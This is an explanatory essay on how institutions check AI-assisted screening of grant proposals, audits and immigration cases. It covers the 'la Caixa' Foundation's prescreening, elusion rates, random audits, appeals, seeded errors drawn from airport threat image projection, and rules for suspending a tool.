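Having a person review every case is the safest rule, but it saves no reading, and there is more to read each year. Times Higher Education's *Research funders ‘flooded with AI-assisted applications’* (2026) reports that 12 research funders received 57% more applications on average in 2025 than in 2022.

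Reviewing only rejections works well before peer review, because peer reviewers will read whatever the software keeps.

Reviewing only uncertain cases saves time, but the institution needs a way to identify them. The model's confidence may not help, as the UK transport ministry found when its model reported near-total confidence in every answer. Disagreement between two tools may be a better signal, although both tools can make the same mistake.

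Under the last rule, staff read the cases that the software flags and a random sample of the rest. The sample is usually too small to catch many of the cases that the software should have flagged but didn't, but staff can use it to estimate how often the software makes this mistake.

The table applies these rules to the Indian screening trial, in which the language model kept 244 proposals and discarded 715. It assumes that an officer needs 15 minutes per proposal and always agrees with the committee. The uncertain cases are the 314 proposals on which the language model and the keyword method disagreed. Under the last rule, officers read the 244 proposals that the model kept and 100 chosen at random from those it discarded.

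| Rule | Proposals officers read | Hours | Proposals the committee wanted but the funder loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 959 | 240 | 0 |
| Only rejections | 715 | 179 | 0 |
| Uncertain cases | 314 | 79 | Up to 68 |
| Flagged cases plus a random sample | 344 | 86 | About 151 |

Reading the random sample rescues few proposals, but about 24 of the 100 in it would be ones the committee wanted. If officers read the sample before the funder sends any rejections, they still have time to read the other 615.

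Lonkar (2026), in *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition*, treats routing as a trade-off between the risk of an unread error, the cost of review and the number of reviewers available. The paper is theoretical and tests no system, but a simple version of the idea is easy to apply. A case is worth reading if:

chance of an error × chance that the reviewer notices it × harm of the error > cost of reading

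Suppose a funder thinks losing a good proposal is as bad as wasting 20 hours of staff time, and its officers notice half of the software's errors. Spending 15 minutes reading a screened-out proposal is then worthwhile if the chance that the software was wrong is above 2.5%. A funder that sends people only the cases where the software is nearly undecided would leave many such proposals unread.

### The "la Caixa" Foundation's screening

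The "la Caixa" Foundation has people review only rejections. Its main biomedical call receives several hundred proposals a year for grants of up to €1 million, and funds about one in twenty. Carbonell Cortés, Parra-Rojas and colleagues (2024) describe the screening in *AI-assisted prescreening of biomedical research proposals*. They built or run the system as foundation staff and contractors, but they report its mistakes in some detail.

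Three language models were trained on the full text of past proposals and their peer review scores. They are smaller than the models behind chatbots and classify text instead of holding a conversation. Each model puts every new proposal in a bottom, middle or top class. For the 2023 call, the bottom class corresponded to scores below 5.54 on a scale from 1 to 8. The foundation flags a proposal only if all three models put it in the bottom class. Two people who have served on earlier selection committees then look at it, and if either has a reasonable doubt about rejecting it, the proposal goes to peer review.

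Requiring all three models to agree greatly reduces the number of proposals flagged. In a 2022 trial, at least one model put 216 of the 546 proposals in the bottom class, but all three agreed on only 116. However, the models all learned from the same past scores, so they can make the same mistakes. The foundation warned its reviewers that the models may flag a good proposal because it is unlike earlier ones.

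Nature's *When AI rejects your grant proposal* (2025) reports that the software flagged 122 of 714 proposals in the 2025 round and that two reviewers reinstated 46. "la Caixa" Foundation's *Results of the Call* (2025) confirms that 714 researchers applied, that the foundation rejected 76 proposals after the software flagged them and two people agreed, and that 638 went to peer review, but it does not say how many were flagged or reinstated. The 2024 and 2026 figures below come from the foundation's *Results of the Call* for those years.

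| Round | Submitted | Flagged by all three models | Reinstated | Rejected after the check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 (trial only) | 546 | 116 | 30 (26%) | None |
| 2023 | 493 | 98 | 35 (36%) | 63 |
| 2024 | 580 | Not published | Not published | 41 |
| 2025 | 714 | 122 | 46 (38%) | 76 |
| 2026 | 800 | Not published | Not published | 78 |

Impact Europe, a network of social investors, says around 12% of proposals are removed. That is about right for 2023, but the share was between 7% and 11% in the next three rounds.

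The check saves reviewers some work. At least three experts review each proposal, so removing 76 proposals in 2025 avoided at least 228 full reviews but required 244 quick checks. If a full review takes three hours and a quick check takes 20 minutes, the net saving was about 600 hours, or roughly two hours for each of the 284 experts who reviewed that year. Many of the people who did the checks in the trial doubted that the saving justified the effort, and some suggested a lottery among eligible proposals instead. The foundation answered that any reduction in weak proposals helps, and that larger programmes could gain more.

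A wrong rejection can affect a researcher's chances in two rounds. Under the rules in "la Caixa" Foundation's *caixaresearch health call* (2026), if a proposal fails this check, its leader and principal investigators cannot lead a proposal in the next call. The same ban applies after a peer review score below 6.00, but those researchers have had a full review.

### Errors among the confirmed rejections

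The 38% reversal rate counts only the proposals that the reviewers reinstated, so it doesn't measure how many of the software's mistakes they missed. If 46 of the 122 flagged proposals deserved peer review and the reviewers found all of them, the rate would be 38%. It would also be 38% if 76 deserved peer review and the reviewers found 46 but missed the other 30, in which case almost 40% of the confirmed rejections would be wrong.

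The reversal rate is also a poor measure of the software's errors, because reviewers reinstate a proposal whenever one of them has a doubt. In 2022 and 2023, they reinstated 65 flagged proposals. One reached the interview stage and none won funding, whereas about ten of 65 average proposals would have reached interviews. Most of the reinstated proposals were probably weak, as the models had predicted, but reviewers were right to be cautious because an unnecessary peer review does less harm than a wrong rejection.

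The 2022 trial is the best evidence about proposals whose rejection reviewers upheld. The foundation ran the software and the human check in parallel with its normal process, so every proposal still went to peer review. Two proposals that both reviewers would have rejected went on to win grants. The software had flagged one of them, and the other was among 13 unflagged proposals that the foundation had mixed in with the rest.

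Both projects were very different from those the call normally funds. Carbonell Cortés and colleagues suggest that the reviewers may have accepted the flag on the first project because agreeing with the software was easier than justifying an exception. Models and people can both mark work down because it is unfamiliar, and a second reviewer then offers little protection.

The flagged proposal that won a grant was probably one of the 116. If so, one of the 86 proposals that the full process would have rejected deserved funding, or about 1% (Wilson interval 0.2% to 6%). The call funds about 5% of all proposals, so the screen probably selects weaker ones, but one trial isn't enough to tell how much weaker they are.

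Since 2023, rejected proposals have had no peer review, so nobody can count such mistakes. The foundation could send a random 25 of its 76 rejections to peer review without telling the reviewers which ones they were. This would take 75 extra reviews, and if none of the 25 did well, up to about 13% of the rejections could still be wrong. The foundation would learn more by repeating the full trial every few years, but that would take 228 reviews.

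UKRI has chosen a safer starting point, a trial in which no applicant can lose a grant. Under changes that began in October 2026, it will compare what AI would have concluded about past applications with the decisions people made. This will identify funded projects that the AI would have rejected. However, UKRI will not be able to tell whether the AI was right to prefer a project that UKRI turned down, because in most cases nobody carried out that project.

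### The elusion rate

The share of discarded cases that the tool should have kept is called the elusion rate:

elusion rate = wrongly discarded cases ÷ all discarded cases

Nagarajappa and colleagues do not report the elusion rate for the Indian trial, but their counts are enough to calculate it. The language model discarded 715 proposals, including 175 that the committee wanted, so its elusion rate was 24.5%. The keyword method discarded 589, including 68 that the committee wanted, so its rate was 11.5%.

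The baseline for both figures is the committee's overall selection rate of 33.7%. If the language model had picked its 715 discards at random, about 241 of them would have been proposals the committee wanted. It did better than chance, but the share of wanted proposals among its discards was still almost three-quarters of the share in the full set.

The comparison matters even more when the cases to be found are rare. Suppose 40 of the ministry's 2,000 charities have misused money, and the software selects 40 honest ones for audit. It has missed every case of misuse, yet its elusion rate is 40 ÷ 1,960, or 2%. A supplier could truthfully claim that 98% of the charities it left out were sound. The ministry should therefore also ask for recall, which here is zero:

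recall = cases found ÷ (cases found + elusion rate × discarded cases)

### Sampling the discard pile

Lawyers have the most experience of measuring elusion. In American lawsuits, each side has to hand over documents that are relevant to the dispute, and there may be millions to search. Lawyers use software to pick out the relevant documents, then read a random sample of the documents it rejects. If the sample contains too many relevant documents, they improve the search.

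*Da Silva Moore v. Publicis Groupe* (2012), the first US court opinion to approve this kind of software, concerned about three million emails and other documents. The protocol included a final check of 2,399 randomly chosen discarded documents, enough to estimate any share to within 2 percentage points with 95% confidence. But 1% of three million documents is 30,000, so even a small error in the estimate can represent a lot of evidence.

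A smaller sample can detect a very bad tool but not a moderately bad one.

| Discarded documents read | Chance of finding an error if the elusion rate is 1% | Chance of finding an error if the elusion rate is 5% | Upper end of the Wilson interval if the sample contains no error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 18% | 64% | 16% |
| 60 | 45% | 95% | 6% |
| 100 | 63% | 99% | 4% |
| 300 | 95% | Almost 100% | 1% |

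Either Indian tool would probably have failed a check of just 20 discards. But officers would need to read about 135 discards from each tool to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between elusion rates of 24.5% and 11.5%. At 15 minutes per proposal, reading all 270 would take nearly 70 hours.

Sampling saves less work for a funder than for a law firm. A law firm that reads a sample of 2,399 documents out of three million avoids almost all of the reading. A funder that reads 300 of 715 screened-out proposals has already read 42% of them, and might as well read the rest and put every good one it finds back into consideration.

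As with flagged charities, the readers should not be able to guess what the software decided. Mixing in some documents that the software kept prevents this and shows whether the readers recognise relevant documents.

### Brazil's ALICE

In audit, nobody looks at the organisations that are not selected. The ministry needs 100 hours to read the reports of the 80 charities that come closest to an audit. At the same speed, reading the reports of all 2,000 charities would take 2,500 hours, about a year and a half of one officer's time. Reading the reports of a random 100 of the other 1,920 would add only 125 hours and show how often the software had misread a report.

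Brazil has used software to direct auditors' attention since the mid-2010s. ALICE (a Portuguese acronym for "analyser of tenders, contracts and notices") began at the Office of the Comptroller General, the federal government's internal audit body. The Federal Court of Accounts, which audits the government from outside, also uses it. ALICE collects new tender notices every day and searches them for signs of irregularity, such as a requirement that unnecessarily restricts who can bid. It emails alerts to auditors, who decide whether to investigate.

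Text analysis suits this task better than searching annual reports for misuse. If a notice unlawfully restricts competition, the restriction is in the text, so an auditor can read the passage and judge it directly. An early alert also lets the agency correct the notice before anyone signs a contract. But the notice doesn't show whether companies have secretly agreed on their prices, so ALICE can't detect such agreements there.

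Brazilian authorities credit ALICE with helping them suspend or cancel tenders worth billions of reais. That figure is the total value of the tenders, which is much larger than any loss the auditors prevented, and an agency may later reissue a cancelled tender. The figure also leaves out how many alerts the auditors dismissed and how many irregular tenders produced no alert. ALICE does not seem to have a published elusion rate. Odilla (2023), in *Bots against corruption*, examined 31 Brazilian anti-corruption tools and found that most of the government's own tools still lacked transparency.

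### Selective labels

An audit office cannot calculate an elusion rate from its ordinary records, because it knows the outcome only for the organisations it audited. Researchers call such data selective labels. Open Contracting Partnership's *Let’s get real about AI’s potential to end corruption in procurement* describes the same problem in procurement data, where a contract recorded as clean may involve corruption that nobody discovered.

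Selective labels can make a wrong prediction look right. For example, an audit office might oversee 1,000 municipalities in the north and 1,000 in the south, with serious irregularities in 10% of the municipalities in each region. The office can carry out 100 audits a year, and its software assigns 80 to the north because of a few old scandals.

| | North | South |
|---|---|---|
| Municipalities with irregularities | 100 | 100 |
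| Audits in year 1 | 80 | 20 |
| Irregularities found in year 1 | 8 | 2 |
| Audits in year 2 | 100 | 0 |
| Irregularities found in year 2 | 10 | 0 |
| Total found | 18 | 2 |

After the first year, the office retrains the software on its records, treating municipalities without a recorded irregularity as clean. The north now appears to have four times as many irregularities as the south, so the software assigns every audit to the north. After the second year, the north appears to have nine times as many. This difference exists only in the records. The municipalities have not changed, whereas the winning charity's bids in the earlier funding example did improve.

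An analyst could catch this by dividing the number of irregularities by the number of audits, which gives 10% in both regions for the first year. The south's rate can't be calculated for the second year because nobody audited it. The calculation can also mislead if auditors search harder where they expect to find something, or if the software picks the riskiest municipalities in one region and ordinary ones in the other.

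The "la Caixa" Foundation could create a similar loop. Carbonell Cortés and colleagues expect that screened-out proposals will be used, along with the lowest-scoring ones, as examples of weak proposals when the models are retrained. Human experts are supposed to check those examples. But if the two reviewers and the models have all undervalued an unusual project, the models will learn to reject similar projects with more confidence.

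### Random audits

The remedy is to choose some audits at random. The results of those audits represent the whole group, including organisations that the software would have ignored.

There is little direct evidence on random audits as a check on text analysis, so the best evidence comes from taxation. The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) has audited random samples of tax returns on and off since the 1960s, and uses the results to improve the formula that selects returns for ordinary audits. The problem of learning only from selected cases is the same in text analysis, but tax returns consist mostly of numbers that other records can often confirm, so auditors may find errors in them more reliably than in a charity's annual reports.

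Random audits can also reveal that an agency has been pursuing the wrong goal. *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits* (Elzayn et al., 2025) estimated that the IRS audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of other taxpayers. It used random audits to simulate different ways of selecting returns. Choosing the returns with the most unpaid tax would not have led to higher audit rates for Black taxpayers, but trying to minimise audits that found nothing tended to increase their rate. An audit office that judges its software only by the share of flags that auditors confirm could make the same mistake.

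From 2003, Brazil's Office of the Comptroller General used a public lottery to choose which municipalities' spending to audit. In *A Machine Learning Approach to Analyze and Support Anticorruption Policy*, Ash, Galletta and Giommoni (2025) used the audit results to train a model on municipal budgets. In their simulations, audits selected by the model found almost twice as many corrupt municipalities as the same number of random audits. This is a strong argument for using software to select audits, but also for keeping the lottery, because the random audits supplied the data that trained and tested the model. The model used budget figures, not text, so a tool that reads reports may do better or worse.

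In the two-region example, the audit office could choose 20 of its 100 yearly audits at random, 10 in the north and 10 in the south. It would expect to find one irregularity in each region per year, which is too few to conclude anything. After five years, it would expect five irregularities from 50 random audits in each region. The Wilson interval for each region would still run from 4% to 21%, but the office would have good reason to doubt that the north was nine times worse.

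### The burden on compliant organisations

The main objection to random audits is that they mostly fall on organisations that have done nothing wrong. If each audit takes 120 hours and 10% of municipalities have irregularities, 20 random audits a year would take the audit office 2,400 hours, and about 18 of them would find nothing serious. Audited organisations also spend time finding records and answering questions, and a small charity might have to neglect the people it serves to do so.

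The IRS planned to audit about 153,000 randomly chosen returns starting in 1995, but cancelled the audits after budget cuts and complaints in Congress about the burden on taxpayers. It resumed random audits for the 2001 tax year with about 46,000 returns, and used information it already held to reduce the number of questions auditors had to ask.

The extra burden is smaller than it first appears, because flagged audits also fall on compliant organisations. Suppose auditors find irregularities in 30% of flagged municipalities. If the office had used those 20 audits on flagged municipalities, 14 would have found nothing serious. Choosing the 20 municipalities at random therefore adds four unnecessary audits a year and misses four irregularities that flagged audits would have found. Each municipality has a 1% chance of a random audit in any year, and being chosen by lottery does not imply suspicion.

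Random audits may also improve the later conduct of the organisations audited. Avis, Ferraz and Finan (2018), in *Do Government Audits Reduce Corruption?*, estimated that a past audit reduced later corruption in Brazilian municipalities by about 8%. However, municipalities that were already honest don't gain this benefit, and auditing flagged municipalities would also produce it.

A mixed method can reduce the cost. The office gives organisations with high scores a greater chance of an audit, but gives every organisation some chance. It then counts each irregularity in inverse proportion to that chance:

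estimated total = sum of (1 ÷ chance of audit) over the irregularities found

In *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation*, Henderson and colleagues (2023) tested a method of this general kind on IRS data. The method gave an unbiased estimate of misreporting across all taxpayers and found about as much unpaid tax as the methods they compared it with.

The IRS can learn from tens of thousands of random audits, while the ministry with 2,000 charities can carry out 40 audits a year. Suppose it gives each of its 60 highest-scoring charities a 50% chance of an audit and uses the remaining ten audits on a random selection of the other 1,940. Auditors find misuse in 12 of the 30 high-scoring charities they visit, and each of those counts as two because only half of the high-scoring group was audited. If they find no misuse among the other ten, the ministry would estimate that 24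 of its charities, or about 1%, have misused money. If they find one case, it counts as 194, and the estimate rises to 218 charities, or about 11%. The ministry would need to combine several years of results, or share a programme of random audits with other ministries, before it could tell whether its software was missing much misuse.

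## Override, appeal and tests of whether the review is real

Sending a case to a person protects an applicant or a charity only if that person can change the outcome. The acting chair of the National Endowment for the Humanities could see that some of the reasons on his spreadsheet were bad, but he could not save the grants.

A reviewer therefore needs the power to reject the output without asking anyone's permission. She must also be able to keep a case open while she asks for more evidence, as the audit officer did when she requested the lunch club's minutes. If the screen offers only "accept" and "reject", a reviewer with doubts has to guess.

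She also needs a way to suspend the tool. Suppose she opens three reports in one morning and finds that the software skipped the last ten pages of each. She can correct those three cases, but the same fault probably affects her colleagues' cases. The ministry could let any reviewer halt new decisions for a day, after which a manager has to fix the fault or record why it is safe to continue.

The power to override a tool means little if using it costs the reviewer a bonus or puts her behind on a target. Requiring a minimum number of overrides would also do harm. If a tool is wrong 4% of the time and reviewers have to overturn 10% of its answers, they must overturn some correct ones. Green notes that European and British guidance treats very frequent agreement with a machine as a sign that the decision is really automated. Green advises improving a tool that needs many overrides, or no longer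 using it.

### Reasons for agreeing as well as disagreeing

The UK Home Office uses a tool called Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC) to recommend immigration decisions and enforcement action. It applies rules to case records and does not analyse documents, but officials review its output in much the same way. Privacy International's *Automating the hostile environment*, based on material the campaign group obtained through freedom of information requests, reports that officials must explain why they reject a recommendation but not why they accept one. They also have longer to change a rejection than an acceptance.

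The Home Office told the ICO, the UK's information regulator, that staff are free to accept or reject recommendations and have no targets for either. But rejecting a recommendation takes more work than accepting one. Neither source gives the share of recommendations that officials accept, so the effect of the extra work is unknown.

Suppose an officer has four hours for 40 cases and needs five minutes to read each one, which leaves her 40 minutes. If she can accept the software's recommendation with one click but must spend ten minutes justifying each override, she has time for only four overrides. If the software is wrong in eight cases, she must work late or let four mistakes stand. In the same 40 minutes, she could spend one minute writing a reason for every case, whether she accepts or overrides the recommendation.

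Requiring reviewers to give a written justification when they override the system might discourage careless overrides. Green lists this requirement among the measures that researchers still need to evaluate. Even if it works, it does not discourage reviewers from accepting the system's output without checking it.

Writing reasons before seeing the output, as the audit officer did in the lunch club case, also solves this problem, because the reviewer doesn't yet know whether she agrees with it. Some reviewers will paste the same sentence into every case, but an auditor can easily find the repeats.

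### What to record

The system should save most of the record automatically, since a busy reviewer will not copy out a prompt.

| Entry | How it helps |
|---|---|
| Tool version and settings | An auditor can find every other case that a faulty version handled. |
| Prompt or keyword list | A court can compare the question the tool answered with the published criterion. |
| Text the tool read | An applicant can show that the missing answer was on a page the tool never processed. |
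| Output, with any quoted passages | An applicant can point to the sentence that the tool misread. |
| Reviewer's first judgement | An auditor can measure how often the output changed reviewers' minds. |
| Final judgement and reasons | An applicant knows what to contest, and a court can check that the reasons existed before the dispute. |
| Time spent on the case | An auditor can find decisions made faster than anyone could have read the file. |

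The record must include the output itself, because a language model may give a different answer to the same prompt the next day, and the supplier may have withdrawn that version of the model by the time a case reaches court. The record should also show who or what wrote each finding. Otherwise a judge may struggle to tell what the evaluators decided for themselves, as could happen in Trax's case against the Army.

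Keeping all these files is a burden because they contain trade secrets and personal details, which the institution has to protect for as long as someone can bring a claim.

### Notice and correction

An organisation cannot correct a misreading that it does not know about. The ministry should tell the organisation that software analysed its documents, which pages the software read, what it found and where, and which official made the decision. The ministry should also explain how to reply. If the ministry wrote to the lunch club about the £18,400 payment on page 11, the treasurer could answer in five minutes by pointing to the note on page 27.

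People often do not get this information. Poland used a scoring system to decide what help unemployed people could apply for, and HIIG, a German internet research institute, reports that applicants did not know the nature of the system. Lawyers quoted in Privacy International's complaint about IPIC say they have seen no evidence that the people affected are told about IPIC. They also say that officials sometimes accept its recommendations without recording reasons.

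The usual objection to notice is that people will game the system. The Home Office gave this reason for refusing to say which decisions IPIC makes recommendations about. Privacy International replies that knowing the type of recommendation would not show anyone how the tool produces it, which seems right. The objection is stronger for a keyword list, since applicants could copy the words. An institution can keep the full list private during a competition and still show each applicant the passages that counted against their application. Notice before an audit might give a dishonest charity time to alter its records, so the ministry could collect the records before disclosing the flag.

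Correcting a misreading should be quick and informal. An official checks the page the organisation mentions and, if the organisation is right, withdraws the finding before anyone acts on it. An appeal needs someone who took no part in the first decision. That person should read the documents and the objection before seeing the machine's output or the first reviewer's answer, and have the power to restore the grant or order a new evaluation. Running the same tool again will probably repeat the mistake, so it does not count as an appeal.

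Green is sceptical of rights to human review after an automated decision. The person harmed has to request the review, and many people do not know that they can or lack the means to do so. The review can also take so long that the harm has already happened.

### A $450 million contract and a $5,977 balance

Trax protested against the Army's roughly $450 million award and, when that failed, went to court. North Carolina Central University, a historically Black university, had much less to gain from a dispute. Its humanities grant helped staff use the university's archives to create teaching materials. The government terminated the grant in April 2025 after ChatGPT linked the project to DEI. According to HBCU Gameday's *Chat GPT used by DOGE to cut funding at HBCU*, the award totalled $89,110 over four years, and the university had $5,977 left to spend.

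A $300,000 lawsuit would cost less than 0.1% of the Army contract's value but 50 times the university's remaining balance. The comparison exaggerates Trax's advantage somewhat, because a contractor spends much of a contract's value on doing the work. The university may also care about its reputation, but suing alone over $5,977 would make no financial sense. The chatbot's answer became public because four scholarly and writers' organisations sued over the terminations as a whole.

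An institution that relies on appeals to find its tool's mistakes will therefore hear mostly about those that harmed large organisations. A free appeal on a one-page form would help, as would letting an association bring one complaint for many members. When one appeal reveals a fault, the ministry should also reopen similar cases itself. Some organisations will still stay silent because they need the ministry's goodwill next year, so the ministry also has to look for mistakes that nobody reports.

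### Why an override rate is ambiguous

The share of outputs that reviewers overturn is the easiest statistic to collect, but like the reversal rate at the "la Caixa" Foundation, it does not count the mistakes reviewers miss. Suppose two offices each review 500 flags and correctly overturn ten, a rate of 2%. If the tool made 12 mistakes in the first office and 100 in the second, reviewers missed two mistakes in the first and 90 in the second.

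A seeded error is a known mistake that a manager places in the review queue to see whether reviewers catch it. Suppose the second office mixes 20 wrong flags into its 500 real ones, and reviewers catch six. The catch rate is 30%, with a Wilson interval of roughly 15% to 52%. Twenty tests give only a rough estimate, but even at the upper end, reviewers miss almost half of such mistakes.

The office can combine the two results:

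estimated mistakes by the tool = correct overrides ÷ share of mistakes caught

If reviewers catch 30% of the tool's mistakes, ten correct overrides suggest that it made about 33 mistakes and that 23 went unnoticed. Across the interval for the catch rate, the total ranges from about 19 to 69. The true total in this example is 100, so the estimate is still too low, which can happen when seeded errors are easier to spot than real ones.

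Blind second review can reveal that problem. Another reviewer reads a random sample of decided cases without seeing the machine's output or the first reviewer's answer. If the two disagree, a third person examines the case. If only 23 mistakes remain among the 490 flags that reviewers upheld, a random sample of 60 of those flags should contain about three. If 90 remain, it should contain about 11, and the office would know that its seeded errors were too easy. Published evidence on how well this works with bids or proposals seems scarce. Careful readers often disagree about these documents, so the third reader may find both answers defensible.

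Time per case is useful only for detecting reviews that were too quick to be real. Nobody can read a 6,000-word report in 90 seconds, but a reviewer who leaves it open for half an hour may not be reading it.

| Overrides | Seeded errors caught | Blind second review | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 18 of 20 | Few mistakes found | The tool is accurate and reviewers are paying attention. |
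| 2% | 6 of 20 | Many mistakes found | Reviewers accept the output without checking it, or lack the evidence to check it. |
| 2% | 18 of 20 | Many mistakes found | The seeded errors are too easy. |
| 30% | 18 of 20 | Many overrides were wrong | Reviewers reject correct answers too readily. |

The office can detect the last problem more directly by also seeding outputs it knows to be correct. Without these, a reviewer who rejected everything would get a perfect score.

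### Where seeded errors come from

The best evidence on seeded errors comes from airports. Security officers rarely see a real bomb, and people are more likely to miss things they rarely see. Many airports therefore use threat image projection, in which software adds a picture of a weapon or bomb to the X-ray image of a passenger's bag. The officer presses a button if she suspects something and learns immediately whether the item was fake. People had suggested similar tests for radar operators and factory inspectors by the 1960s. In an early evaluation for the US Federal Aviation Administration, Maguire and Dunn studied threat image projection on a machine that also detected explosives automatically, so the officers were partly reviewing the machine's output.

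Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, analysed about 1.2 million of these tests, taken by 728 officers at a European airport over four years. They compared the results with 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through security. Officers who were better at finding the fake items were also better at finding the real ones. On average, officers found 79% of the real items. Scoring one standard deviation higher on the fake items multiplied the odds of finding a real one by about 1.5, which would raise a typical officer's chance from 79% to roughly 85%.

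This is good evidence that seeded errors measure something real, although an earlier study that Buser and colleagues cite found the link in one set of data and not in another. It does not show that the tests make officers better at their job. Scores rose over the four years, but the officers may have become familiar with the pictures. The officers also found a larger share of the fake items than of the real ones, so an office should assume that its catch rate for seeded errors overstates its catch rate for real ones.

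The study also shows how many tests it takes to judge one person. Reliability is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between people. About 100 tests per officer gave a reliability of 0.7, which Buser and colleagues consider enough for a first indication. They recommend at least 0.8 if the score has consequences for the officer, which took 214 tests on average. If r is the reliability of a set of tests, then for k times as many tests:

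reliability = k × r ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × r)

With 20 tests instead of 100, k is 0.2 and the reliability falls to about 0.3. Most of the difference between two reviewers' scores would then be due to chance. If 4% of cases contain a seeded error, a reviewer who handles ten cases a day would need about a year to see 100 seeded errors. Most grants offices should therefore use seeded errors to assess the whole review process rather than individual staff.

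People can disagree about whether a proposal is out of scope, whereas a bag at a security checkpoint either contains a gun or doesn't. Seeded errors are therefore suited to testing whether reviewers catch clear mistakes, such as a quotation that doesn't appear in the bid or a payment flagged as unexplained when the accounts do explain it. They are a much weaker test of whether reviewers can judge originality.

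### Gaming, surveillance and harm

Reviewers may learn to recognise the fakes. Airport officers have reported spotting some test images because they looked artificial. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025) tested this with 83 officers and 600 images in *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*. About one image in six had a visible flaw, such as a bomb lying at an odd angle to everything else in the tray. The researchers estimated that removing the flaws that helped officers would raise the share of missed items only from 11.7% to 12.8%.

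An invented charity with an unfamiliar name might be much easier to recognise as fake than a badly placed image of a bomb. It would be better to use the tool's real mistakes on closed cases, with the names and dates changed, and to replace them before staff start warning each other. Difficulty also matters, because when officers at Buser and colleagues' airport found more than 90% of the fake items, the tests became worse at measuring differences between officers. *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance* recommends a large and representative set of items for the same reason.

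Staff may also object to being watched, and this concern is serious because some airports reward or penalise officers according to their scores, and European rules require extra training for those below a threshold. A reviewer who fears punishment may reject anything doubtful or avoid reporting that she had too little time. The office should tell staff that it uses seeded errors, publish only team results, and look first at the workload and the screen when results are poor. It should treat logged times the same way. Some staff will still dislike being watched, but otherwise the office would be relying on review without knowing whether it works.

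The worst outcome would be an audit or a rejected bid caused by a seeded error. At the airport, the officer must examine the bag again without the fake item. A document system similarly needs to block any letter or payment change until it has removed the seeded output and a person has reviewed the true one. Testing on closed cases is safer still, because no decision is pending. If the office has to use live cases, a different person should make the real decision, because the false flag may still influence the first reviewer.

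### Who answers for the tool

An office whose reviewers caught six of 20 seeded errors could blame the reviewers. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, argues that people are often blamed in this way when they have limited control over an automated system. She coined the term "moral crumple zone" to stress that such blame protects the technology's reputation at the expense of the person closest to it.

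One of her cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. No instrument directly showed the water level, so the operators inferred it from another tank, which was full. They concluded that there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps, which made the accident much worse. Newspapers blamed human error, but other people had designed the control room, and managers had known about clogged filters for weeks.

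Another example is the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot handed control to the pilots, and they failed to recover from a stall. Two of the three had mostly monitored automated aircraft and had little practice flying by hand. Elish explains that, under the certification rules, an autopilot works correctly if it gives the pilot the specified time to take over. If the pilot then fails, only the human error is recorded as a malfunction. A supplier of scoring software could similarly argue that its product worked, because a reviewer had the chance to reject every score.

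Elish does not claim that operators are blameless or that this always happens. When the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s, the blame went to the manufacturer. The technicians could not have known about the fault, and investigators had spent months on the causes before the story became public. Elish is writing about public perceptions of blame, mainly in the United States, not about legal liability. A grants officer usually has more time than a pilot in a stall, but an officer with 36 seconds per rejection has little more real control than the pilot.

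If responsibility should follow control, a reviewer should answer for a mistake that she had the evidence, time and authority to catch. Removing that responsibility would be unwise because people check more carefully when they have to account for their decisions. The senior official who approved the tool should answer for its errors, the workload and the design of the review, because only that person can change them. The supplier should answer for defects and undisclosed changes, and the purchase contract needs to include this. The institution should name the senior official before the tool goes into use, while nobody has a reason to avoid the job.

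### When failed tests should stop the tool

That official also needs a rule for stopping, set before the results come in. Otherwise there will always be a reason to wait for one more round of tests. Poland introduced its scoring system in 2014 and by December 2019 had decided to scrap it. AlgorithmWatch's *Poland* attributes the decision to outside criticism from campaigners, judges and a human rights watchdog.

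Suppose the ministry requires reviewers to catch at least 80% of seeded errors. Six out of 20 is a clear failure, because the whole confidence interval lies below 80%. Fourteen out of 20 is uncertain, with an interval of 48% to 85%, so the ministry has to choose who bears the risk. If it stops only after a clear failure, organisations bear it. If it requires the whole interval to be above 80%, reviewers must catch all 20, or at least 88 out of 100. This stricter rule is appropriate for terminations and audits, while the first may be enough for sorting proposals by topic.

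A failed test may mean that reviewers need more time, the full file or a better screen, rather than that the tool is bad. The ministry can fix these problems and test again, but it should not act on the tool's output in the meantime. If better review does not help and blind second review keeps finding mistakes, the ministry should follow Green's advice and give up the tool.

The ministry should stop using the tool at once, without waiting for statistics, after failures such as a seeded error that reaches a real decision, a new model version that nobody has tested, or a record that does not show what the tool read. It also needs a way to carry on without the tool, such as a longer deadline or a lottery among eligible proposals. Otherwise, managers will find it very hard to switch the tool off.

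Suspending the tool does not help organisations it has already harmed. If the ministry suspends it in March, officials should use the record to find decisions the same version influenced in January and February, and have someone reread them. They should start with small organisations that did not appeal, because companies with lawyers have probably complained already.
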